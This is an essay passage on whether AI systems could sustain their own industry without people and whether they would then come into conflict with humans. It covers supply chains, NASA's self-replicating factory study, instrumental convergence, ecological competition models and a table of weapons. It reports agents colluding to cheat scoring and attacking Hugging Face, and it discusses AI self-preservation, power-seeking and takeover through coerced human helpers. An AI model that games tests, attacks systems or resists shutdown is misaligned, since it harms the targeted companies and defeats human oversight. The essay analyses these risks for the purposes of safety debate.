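Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. An AI system trying to run the factories without these people would face the same problem.

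Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of that skill, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra adds that future systems may be very good at learning unfamiliar jobs. They could read the manuals, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error, so a new task would be only a setback.

There is a separate dispute over whether automating the work would be profitable. Lee questions whether people are the bottleneck in a chip plant, since replacing them would save some salaries but might not make the plant run faster. Collier and Cotra answer that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to open new plants elsewhere. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage is of expertise, which is harder to automate than routine labour.

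There is very little public evidence on how far chip plants have already automated. Modern plants move wafers between machines on overhead rails, with hardly any human handling. Lee assumes that most other routine work is automated too, and that the remaining staff are there to fix machines, including at night. That fits the estimate that a processor plant still needs about 3,000 workers. Cotra says that finding out how physically automated TSMC is would be a good research project, so neither Cotra nor Lee is relying on a measurement.

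The profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier asked who would bother to train AI on the many thousands of obscure components that chipmaking depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work in bulk, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one broad set of training data. Her forecast depends heavily on this analogy, but the text used to train language models was already on the internet, whereas somebody has to record or simulate the physical work to train robots.

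### NASA's lunar factory and the last few per cent

Engineers studied a version of this problem in the summer of 1980, when a team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory for NASA that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would dig up lunar soil, extract the useful elements, cast and machine parts, and assemble them into more machinery under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make its own weight in new equipment every year.

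The main difficulty was closure, the share of its own parts, materials and labour that an industrial system can supply. The team divided closure into matter, energy and information, so the factory had to make every part, power every process and control all of it. It also had to make enough parts, fast enough. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put attainable closure at 90 to 96%. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", named after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

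The last few per cent are hard partly because of chemistry. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron but only 14.4 parts per million copper. For an imaginary machine that is half iron and 1% copper:

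Iron: 0.5 ÷ (0.93 × 0.132) ≈ 4 kg of soil

Copper: 0.01 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 750 kg of soil

Four kilograms of soil would yield all the iron needed for one kilogram of machine, but only about 0.05 grams of the 10 grams of copper needed. The team found the same pattern in real mixtures of materials. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gave over 90% closure in every case they tried. To reach 100%, a factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory designed around 18 elements would have to process only 45, so careful design can avoid much of the extra processing.

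Parts raise a similar problem, because a new machine added to fill one gap may contain parts that the factory can't make either. If each kind of part requires on average *m* further kinds, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up needing 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*), which is 2,000 when *m* is 0.5 and 100,000 when it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice the list must be finite, because the world's existing industry makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Gilbreath say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

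Their vitamin parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and so cheap to ship. An AI population runs on microelectronics, so it could make 99% of its industry by weight and still die out for lack of chips. A closure figure based on weight is therefore a poor measure of whether it would survive.

The need for information looks easier to meet than it did in 1980. The lunar factory needed either a computer able to run a whole industry or humans on Earth to operate it by remote control, and AI may eventually be able to run it instead. Still, automation has a history of optimistic plans. In *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a Japanese plan for a factory in which 10 people would do the work of about 750, and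 a FANUC plant where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Nobody has yet built a factory that can reproduce itself from raw materials.

### How many people would still have to help

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has counted them, and the answer depends on how much of a Chilean copper miner or a German lorry driver one assigns to AI. Starting from 30 million for the sake of the arithmetic, and keeping the AI population the same size:

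| Share of the work automated | People left |
|---|---|
| None | 30 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

The Japanese factory plan would have cut the workforce from 750 to 10, a reduction of 98.7%. The same reduction across the whole supply chain would leave 400,000 people working in it.

Cotra cares about these numbers because AI systems might not have to reduce the number of people they need to zero. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. AI Impacts' objection that an AI would need the cooperation of too many people would then be much weaker. Three thousand people is the population of a small town, and an AI system with enough money could hire that many. They might not need much training either. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells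 them. Lee agrees that a society run this way could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would require tens of millions of people, and he hopes people would refuse to take part.

He objects to the smaller numbers because of the last 1% of each job. Companies often find it cheaper to have a simple robot do most of a task and pay a person to bring it the parts, unload the truck or fix the machine. Those leftover tasks are scattered across the world, so one person can't do the last 1% of a hundred different jobs. If AI systems need metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck, and the same goes for logging sites, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings.

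Suppose, as an invented example, that the supply chain has 10,000 mines, plants, ports and depots, and each needs at least 20 people to cover every shift. That makes 200,000 people, however small their share of the work. To get down to 3,000, the AI systems would have to abandon or completely automate most of the sites. They might be able to abandon many, because a small AI population would have no use for most of what the present economy makes. But Collier's question about obscure components applies here too, because it is hard to tell which sites the chips depend on.

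Growth could also keep the number of human workers high. If companies automated 99% of the work while the AI industry grew a hundredfold, the industry would still employ 30 million people. A company trying to make money has a reason to expand like this, but an AI system trying to escape its dependence on humans might prefer to stay small.

The number of helpers matters more for control than for survival. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while humans still did essential physical jobs, so she warns against waiting until they are self-sufficient before taking precautions.

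### How fast a robot-run industry could grow

Some economists think growth would be very fast once machines could do every job. At present, extra factories are of limited use without extra workers. If factories could also make robot workers, their output could be used to build more factories and robots, which would produce still more.

In a one-product version, suppose that 100 machines can make 80 more in a year, after replacing those that wear out. If all the new machines go to work, the stock grows by 80% a year and doubles in about 14 months. If people take half of the new machines for other uses, the stock grows by 40% a year and doubles in about 25 months.

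Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast a real economy could grow if it were fully automated. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With American production methods and no new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of the total.

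Getting started would take longer, since few of the robots and automated factories exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years. Robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, but Binder counts every kind of robot.

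Binder argues that if a few tasks resisted automation, people released from other jobs could do them. With one task in 20 left for humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This may be right, but such growth would do little to make AI systems self-sufficient. An economy that is 95% automated would still stop if the people died, even if it were 20 times as large.

The larger weakness is that the model assumes each industry can expand by buying more of its usual inputs. A 402-row table can't show whether Zeiss could double its output of lithography mirrors every year, or how long its new staff, human or robot, would take to learn the work. Binder also starts from AI that can do everything humans do, and says nobody knows whether that will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His result is best read as an estimate of the pace once self-sufficiency is close, and is not much use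 for predicting the date.

NASA's team got even faster growth from simpler assumptions. If each lunar factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 after ten working years. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that there would be 12,367 if all the factories cooperated on each new one. By then, they would have to finish a new 100-ton factory every 43 minutes and put it straight to work, a rate no construction site has come close to.

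### A forecast by chatbots

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, used ChatGPT to help list 21 technologies that AI systems would need to sustain themselves, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, sensing, learning and communication. He then asked language models to grade the difficulty of each from 1 (people could solve it within a few years) to 5 (it might take over a century). The models gave separate grades for development with full human help, with remote help, and with none, on Earth or in space.

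In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased. Self-replication and resource acquisition were among the hardest. Yamakawa concludes that, at the current level of technology, AI systems would probably need more than a century to become independent without human help, and that human help could greatly shorten this. The fifth run, a repeat with Google's Gemini, reversed the pattern. Gemini rated most of the technologies easiest for AI systems alone in space, where they might manage within a few decades.

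Yamakawa warns readers not to trust these predictions too much. They deserve very little weight, because a model that reverses its answer when asked again is not measuring anything stable. The list also includes judging right and wrong by human standards, which got the top difficulty grade for machines without humans to help. It is hard to see why machines would need this ability to survive once there were no humans left. Still, the list is a useful reminder of how many abilities self-sufficiency requires, and its ranking of self-replication agrees with NASA's engineers.

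### The microscopic route

All of these estimates assume roughly the present kind of hardware. Cotra thinks AI systems might skip the robots and chip plants. Systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research, with humans or robots doing the experiments, and design tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines the AI's code eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

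Bacteria show that something this small can reproduce without a factory. They make all their own parts using ordinary chemicals and a source of energy, and a well-fed *E. coli* cell can divide in about 20 minutes. But a bacterium cannot run a large AI model. Someone would have to invent both the replicating machines and a way for them to compute together, and nobody has a working design for such a system. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, though developing a different kind of technology might take decades. Cotra thinks systems that outclass the best human scientists could find one much sooner, and she doesn't see how to prove that the chance of this is very low.

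The answer depends on how much a superior intelligence could discover without long series of experiments. There is no precedent for this, so production figures and labour counts can't settle the question. The robot forecasts should therefore be considered separately from this route, which adds a very uncertain chance that independence comes early.

### Signs to watch for

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds about the robot route over the next two or three years. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable they are. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If production rose rapidly, he would believe that self-sufficiency could come relatively soon, even if the robots were unimpressive. Cotra would also like to see a graph of how robot hands improve, and wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million.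 If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency to come later than she does now.

Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the AI supply chain, but Lee would discount it if humanoids remained rare, because he expects specialised robots to still need a person beside them for the remaining 1% of the work. Cotra most wants a map of the whole supply chain that shows which jobs people do, which jobs robots do, and how many humans could die today without affecting the AI systems. She would track that number from year to year.

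## Would machines and humans have anything to fight over?

AI systems that could run their own industry might still leave humans alone. A conflict would require either a reason for the AI systems to act against people or a resource too scarce for both.

### The case that machines have no urge to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals, since female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

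The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He writes that jets fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. The philosopher Boudry agrees in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026).

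A will to power does not follow from intelligence alone. The argument that AI systems will lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve is weaker. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. These processes don't necessarily produce a survival instinct, but they could do so without Darwinian evolution.

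Pinker dismisses the fear that an AI system would take an instruction too literally, such as by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. This conflicts with his distinction between thinking and wanting. A machine could understand what its owner meant and still have no motive to do it, just as an employee can understand an instruction and not want to follow it.

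### Why almost any goal could make survival useful

The main reply to LeCun and Pinker is instrumental convergence, which does not depend on instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programmed these aims into the robot, but each would help it win at chess. Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

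In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents will share some intermediate goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he expects these to include self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The orthogonality thesis is close to Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting, so the two camps agree more than their tone suggests.

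Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If a precaution would prevent the shutdown but lower the chance of finishing to 85%, a system whose only goal was to finish the task would take the precaution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this point, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper treats self-preservation as one form of power-seeking, since an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything.

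Geoffrey Hinton defends the same inference in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He had described a test of a chatbot and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". The article points out that the chatbot's instructions told it to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered, and spelled out how it might copy itself to a new server. The test is therefore poor evidence of a spontaneous wish to live. Asked about this, Hinton gave an argument that doesn't depend on the test. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals would work out that it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

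Whether an AI system would fight humans for power depends on how much it cares about everything else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they would actually pursue it. Most people could do more of what they want with a stolen fortune, but they don't rob banks. To argue that catastrophe would follow from the usefulness of power, one would have to show that AI systems care so little about the consequences that they would accept the destruction of humanity to gain it. Someone who believes in the danger would answer that people refrain from robbery because they have consciences and fear the police, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a reliable conscience. The dispute is then about how hard it is to train good values, which instrumental convergence cannot settle.

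In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires unchanged, which supports part of Bostrom's list, but no such general bias towards survival or resources. One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no action resembling gathering resources, which is useful because it opens up later choices. Real AI systems also don't have random desires. Companies choose what to train them for, and many commercial tasks go better with more computing power, money and time.

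The thesis is also weaker for small tasks. A system that has to translate a letter in the next ten seconds gains almost nothing from securing its power supply for a century. A system told to maximise a company's profits indefinitely has much more reason to stay running and gather resources.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about what motivates real AI systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated, using records that included the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning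 and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick or tamper with the scoring system.

That motive doesn't require a drive to survive or a wish to rule anyone. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, which would be strange for something with an animal's fear of death. On this point the incident fits LeCun's and Pinker's account of motives. It also fits Omohundro's, because agents with a narrow goal sought information, shared infrastructure and login credentials as means to it. The ended runs are consistent with his account too, since if survival is only a means, an agent should give it up when doing so serves the goal better.

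The evidence is limited because most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, the investigators examined a single week, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. But the agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had no quarrel with them. Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had moved towards taking over the lab. OpenAI has since said that its agents compromised some of the company's own infrastructure, so his observation is out of date, though his view of AI programs' motives may be right.

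### Could machines and humans live in different places?

Even agents that gather resources might have little use for the ones that keep humans alive. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 essay in Scientific American, draws a hopeful comparison with the history of life. Single-celled organisms did not disappear when animals and plants evolved. Some kept their old ways of living, and others moved into the guts of animals. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so perhaps people could persuade them to mine the outer planets, harvest the Sun's energy "and leave the Earth to us".

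The long working lives of probes and rovers support this, but the essay's argument depends on machines being open to persuasion to leave Earth, where they already have power lines, factories and spare parts that an asteroid lacks.

James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep Earth habitable, did not expect machines and humans to go to war. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted electronic beings that would think far faster than humans and regard them much as humans regard plants. He argued that these beings would also suffer on an overheated Earth, so they would join organic life in keeping it cool.

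Lovelock was right that heat is bad for machines, but they can tolerate much more of it than people can. Ordinary chips work in air at up to about 70°C, while very humid air at around 35°C can kill a healthy person within hours. Between those temperatures, a data centre would need more cooling and a person outdoors would die. Machines and humans share an interest in avoiding a climate like that of Venus, but this shared interest only covers temperatures too high for most animals to survive.

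### Land, water and energy

Modern human life depends on much the same energy sources as a data centre, even though human bodies run on food. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, counting all fuels. That is about 2,400 watts per person, around 25 times the energy in the food a person eats. People use it to heat homes, make fertiliser, pump water and move goods. An AI company that outbids a city for electricity may therefore raise the cost of producing and delivering food.

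Machines could compete with humans for land if their numbers kept growing. At the earlier figure of 107 square metres per accelerator in a sunny place, the Sahara's 9 million square kilometres could power about 84 billion accelerators without using any farmland in Europe. Binder calculated that a fully automated economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, a fleet of 20 million accelerators would fill the Sahara, where several million people now live, in about 20 years. After that, sunny farmland would be among the obvious places to expand, and solar panels there would take sunlight from crops.

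Water is easier to share. Data centres can switch from cooling towers to closed loops or seawater at extra cost, but people have no substitute for drinking water. Disputes would mostly be local, and a rich AI company could often end one by paying for different equipment.

Waste heat would be harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity's 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, come to about 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the climate. For a machine industry that released 100 times as much:

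2,000 trillion W ÷ 510 trillion m² ≈ 3.9 W/m²

At 100 times today's energy use, the heat released would warm Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually raise the average temperature by roughly 3°C. At 1,000 times today's use, the heat would be about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the warming would probably exceed 10°C. Energy use that doubled every 20 months would reach the 100-fold level in 11 years and the 1,000-fold level in under 17.

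These figures apply to fusion, nuclear power, fossil fuels, or energy beamed from space. Solar panels on dark ground add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Machines in orbit would radiate their heat into space. A large machine economy would therefore have a practical reason to leave the planet, which supports the Scientific American essay's argument, but it might do a lot of damage before it left.

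### Yudkowsky on sunlight

Moving away might not keep the peace. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because the Sun is large. He had in mind machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth blocks only a tiny fraction of the light:

(Earth's radius)² ÷ (4 × distance to the Sun²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

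Yudkowsky argues that machines would spare the planet only if doing so were worth something to them, however little they had to give up. Many people find it hard to believe that machines would refuse to give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares them to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

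This is a good reply to anyone who relies on size alone, but it doesn't show that the machines would refuse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that AI systems might care about humans very slightly, and that this could be enough if keeping humans alive took so few resources. Humans have given about a sixth of the world's land some form of protection, largely for the sake of species that can offer them nothing in return. However, evolution may be the reason humans care about animals, and a machine need not have inherited that concern.

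Arnault also pays taxes. If a court ordered him to hand over $77, he would do it, whether or not he wanted to. The comparison shows that humans could not count on generosity, but it leaves open whether they could rely on law or bargaining power. Yudkowsky assumes they would have neither, because the machines in his argument are much more powerful than everyone else.

### Landry's argument about hardware's needs

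The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that machines would destroy human life even if they had no hostile goals. He calls his argument substrate needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical stuff that a system consists of. Bostrom starts from an agent's goals and works out what would help to achieve them. Landry starts from the parts and asks what conditions would let them go on existing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

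1. AI systems and their industry become able to maintain and replace themselves.
2. As they learn, copy themselves and make new parts, their software and hardware vary in ways that nobody fully predicts.
3. Variants with effects that help them persist or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
4. Over time the machines therefore change their surroundings to suit hardware.
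5. Conditions that suit hardware are deadly to organisms.
6. No control system can detect and correct all these effects forever, so humans eventually die out.

AI systems are not self-sufficient today, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when they will be. Landry's argument requires only that they become self-sufficient at some point.

The claim about variation is harder to judge. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the copy, so software mutates much less than DNA unless something changes it on purpose. Machines that learn and redesign themselves would change a great deal, and they could test each new design before copying it, which evolution never does. Selection would follow if some variants multiplied faster and passed on whatever made them faster. But the argument doesn't include a rate, and the drift would matter much less if it took a million years rather than fifty.

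Living things have transformed the planet before without intending to. Around 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that gave off oxygen began to change the atmosphere, and the gas was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. But organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still find refuge in mud, deep rock and the human gut.

Machines probably wouldn't need to make the environment deadly to people to suit their hardware. The usual recommendation for the air entering servers is 18 to 27°C, a range most people would find comfortable. Microsoft's nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed suggested that machines benefit from low oxygen, but filling a box with nitrogen is much easier than removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Burning fossil fuels lowers the amount of oxygen in the air by about 0.002% a year. At 100 times that rate, removing a quarter of it would take about 125 years, and each breath would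 then contain roughly as much oxygen as a breath in Mexico City does now. By-products such as heat and toxic waste are a more plausible danger, since they spread beyond the buildings that house the machines.

The last step of Landry's argument needs the most support, because it turns a risk into a certainty. No controller could predict every consequence of a large machine economy, but keeping humans alive would only require holding a limited number of things, such as temperature, oxygen and poisons, within known ranges. A thermostat similarly keeps a house warm without predicting the weather. Landry could answer that the machines in charge of this would also be subject to variation and selection, and that those that devoted resources to people would lose out to those that didn't. That could happen, but whether it must happen depends on how well the controllers check and repair each other,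 and nobody has shown that they would have to fail.

### Competitive exclusion in two equations

In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle holds that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism, together in test tubes, and one of them died out. A different pair of species could coexist when they fed in different parts of the tube.

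The Lotka–Volterra equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe this kind of competition. Let H be the number of humans and M the number of machines, in whatever units are convenient:

dH/dt = r × H × (1 − (H + a × M) ÷ K)

dM/dt = s × M × (1 − (M + b × H) ÷ L)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the populations change. K is the human capacity, the largest human population the world could support without machines, and L is the equivalent for machines. r and s set how fast each population grows when it has plenty of room. The overlap a is the amount of human capacity that one unit of machines uses up, and b is the corresponding effect of humans on machines.

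With invented capacities of 10 for humans and 100 for machines, and with a = 0.05 and b = 1, both populations stop changing when H + 0.05M = 10 and M + H = 100. Substituting 100 − H for M gives 0.95H = 5, so humans settle at about 5.3 and machines at about 94.7. Humans persist at about half the population they would have without machines.

If a rises to 0.2, the machines alone use up 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of human capacity, twice as much as there is, so the human population falls to zero. The table gives more cases, all with b = 1.

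| Machine-on-human overlap (a) | Machine capacity | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 150 | 2.6 | 147.4 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

In this example, humans survive only if a is less than K ÷ L, which is 0.1 when the capacities are 10 and 100. In the bottom rows, which matter most for AI, the overlap is still only 0.05, but the machine economy has grown so large that even this small demand on human resources is fatal. Different needs protect humans only if the overlap falls as fast as the machines multiply. The growth rates r and s affect how long the outcome takes, but not whether humans survive here.

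Real ecosystems often support more competing species than these equations predict. Dozens of plankton species live in the same water on a handful of nutrients, a puzzle that the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson raised in 1961. One of his explanations was that the seasons change conditions before any species can eliminate the others.

The model also leaves out choice, law and ownership. Its humans don't notice their decline, and they never switch anything off or vote to limit data centres. Its machines can't decide to stop expanding. If people own land and the law protects their title, a machine economy can grow around them without taking their land. Machines might also raise human capacity by improving crops or medicine. L describes a machine population that could live on its own, and for today's AI systems L would be close to zero.

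### Ecological models of AI risk

Some researchers want to use models of this kind to give early warning of risk from AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal npj Complexity, derives three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models to help with AI governance, and discusses their limitations. In the example above, someone who could measure the overlap and the two capacities would know that humans were heading for extinction while there were still plenty of them. Nobody has such measurements for AI, and it isn't obvious what would count as one unit of machines.

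*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) deals with a more immediate problem, in which a population of software agents spreads by acquiring computing resources. In its simple theory, successful attempts to acquire resources add agents, and the defences around them remove agents. If agents work better in larger groups, the population has a critical size above which it gains agents faster than it loses them.

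Suppose each agent in a group of N adds 0.5 × N ÷ (N + 1,000) new agents per day, and a tenth of all agents are lost each day. These numbers are invented for illustration. With 100 agents, each adds about 0.045 a day, so the group shrinks. With 1,000, each adds 0.25, so the group grows. The group grows only if it has more than 250 agents, so a test with 50 would make the system look safe. The paper therefore proposes deploying larger populations gradually and measuring how their abilities change as the population grows. Its theory is not meant to predict real populations precisely, and it covers only growth on existing computers.

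### Would selfish machines win?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that LeCun and Pinker are wrong to think AI has escaped evolution. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and succeeds to different degrees, and AI systems do all three. Companies and armed forces copy the systems that serve them best and drop the others. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He adds that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that make sacrifices for others, so AI systems that do little for humans should come to outnumber those that do more.

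Scientific American's essay on evolution gives the example of two future states run by AI, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, becomes more powerful, and may take over the first. It might eventually dispense with its own humans as well.

The size of the selfish state's advantage would depend on what the generous state promises its people. Suppose each state begins with the 100 machines of the earlier growth example, which can make 80 more in a year. The selfish state keeps them all and has about 35,700 after ten years. If the generous state gives half of its new machines to its people every year, it has about 2,900, and its rival is 12 times as large. But if it gives them a fixed 40 machines a year, it has about 17,900, and it stays at about half the size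 of its rival however long they compete. A fixed allowance takes a smaller and smaller share of a growing economy, so competition need not force the state to end it. A state half the size of its rival might still lose a war, though, and people might ask for more as their country got richer.

Hendrycks is persuasive that natural selection will act on AI systems, but less persuasive about which traits it will favor. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, compares the process to domestication. Dog breeders choose friendly dogs, and customers may likewise prefer obedient, harmless AI systems. The comparison works as long as humans do the choosing and can tell a harmless system from one that only looks harmless. If AI systems reproduced without supervision, they would be closer to feral animals, and the paper accepts that this could be very dangerous. Hendrycks thinks people could resist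 this selection pressure by designing the systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

### Mutual need

Other writers think evolution supports the opposite forecast. In a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI and humans are far more likely to cooperate than compete. They reject the idea that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. As a counterexample, they point to the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Many of the species that died out were likely more intelligent than plants.

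According to the essay, one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI currently does none of these. People supply its energy, materials and chips, so it isn't competing with them for resources. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. Like AI Impacts, they think an AI would have reason to keep alive the people it depends on, and they compare those people to plants that produce oxygen.

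Part of this depends on treating humanity as a single owner. When a company buys electricity for its accelerators, some people are supplying the AI system while others may have to pay more to heat their homes. The company is the one competing for electricity, not the system, but the effect on a poor household is the same either way.

The comparison with plants is also less reassuring than it seems. Humans have always depended on plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. Dependence gave them a reason to keep enough plants for their needs and to favour the useful kinds. An AI population that needed human workers would have a similar reason to keep enough of them. If the number it needed fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, as Cotra fears it might, that reason would protect far fewer people.

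Richards and colleagues acknowledge the main exception. If mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous or a drain on resources, and kill them. Richards and colleagues think automation on that scale is a long way off, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. But companies have strong commercial reasons to take those steps, and the people who would have to intervene may profit from them.

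Two groups can benefit each other even when one is much more powerful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could probably eradicate bees if they tried, but they have no reason to, because bees pollinate their crops. If farmers could pollinate an orchard more cheaply with machines, though, they would lose one reason to tolerate bees.

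## Which weapons and disasters hurt one side and spare the other?

If AI systems and humans ever fought, each side would want a weapon that hurt its opponent much more than itself, but most weapons that exploit their different needs would eventually harm both. A disease can't infect chips, but AI systems could lose power if it disabled the people who run the power stations. A power cut would shut down computers without directly stopping anyone's heart, but it would also stop the electric pumps that deliver people's water.

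### Direct and delayed harm

| Weapon or disaster | Effect on people | Effect on today's AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic disease | Illness and death within days or weeks | None directly. Power and repairs fail if too many workers are sick or dead |
| Poisoned food or water | Illness and death | None directly, then the same loss of workers |
| Famine | Death over weeks or months | None directly, then the same loss of workers |
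| Loss of breathable air | Death within minutes | None directly. Nearly all stop within days, with nobody to run them |
| Long power cut | Shortage of clean water within days, hunger later | Shutdown after 1 to 3 days, when the diesel runs out |
| Severed networks | Failed payments, emergency calls and deliveries | Copies keep running but lose touch with users and each other |
| Electromagnetic pulse | No direct injury, but long power cuts | Damage to some electronics, and the same power cuts |
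| Loss of chip factories | Shortages of phones, cars and medical equipment | Half the accelerators gone in roughly 7 to 27 years |
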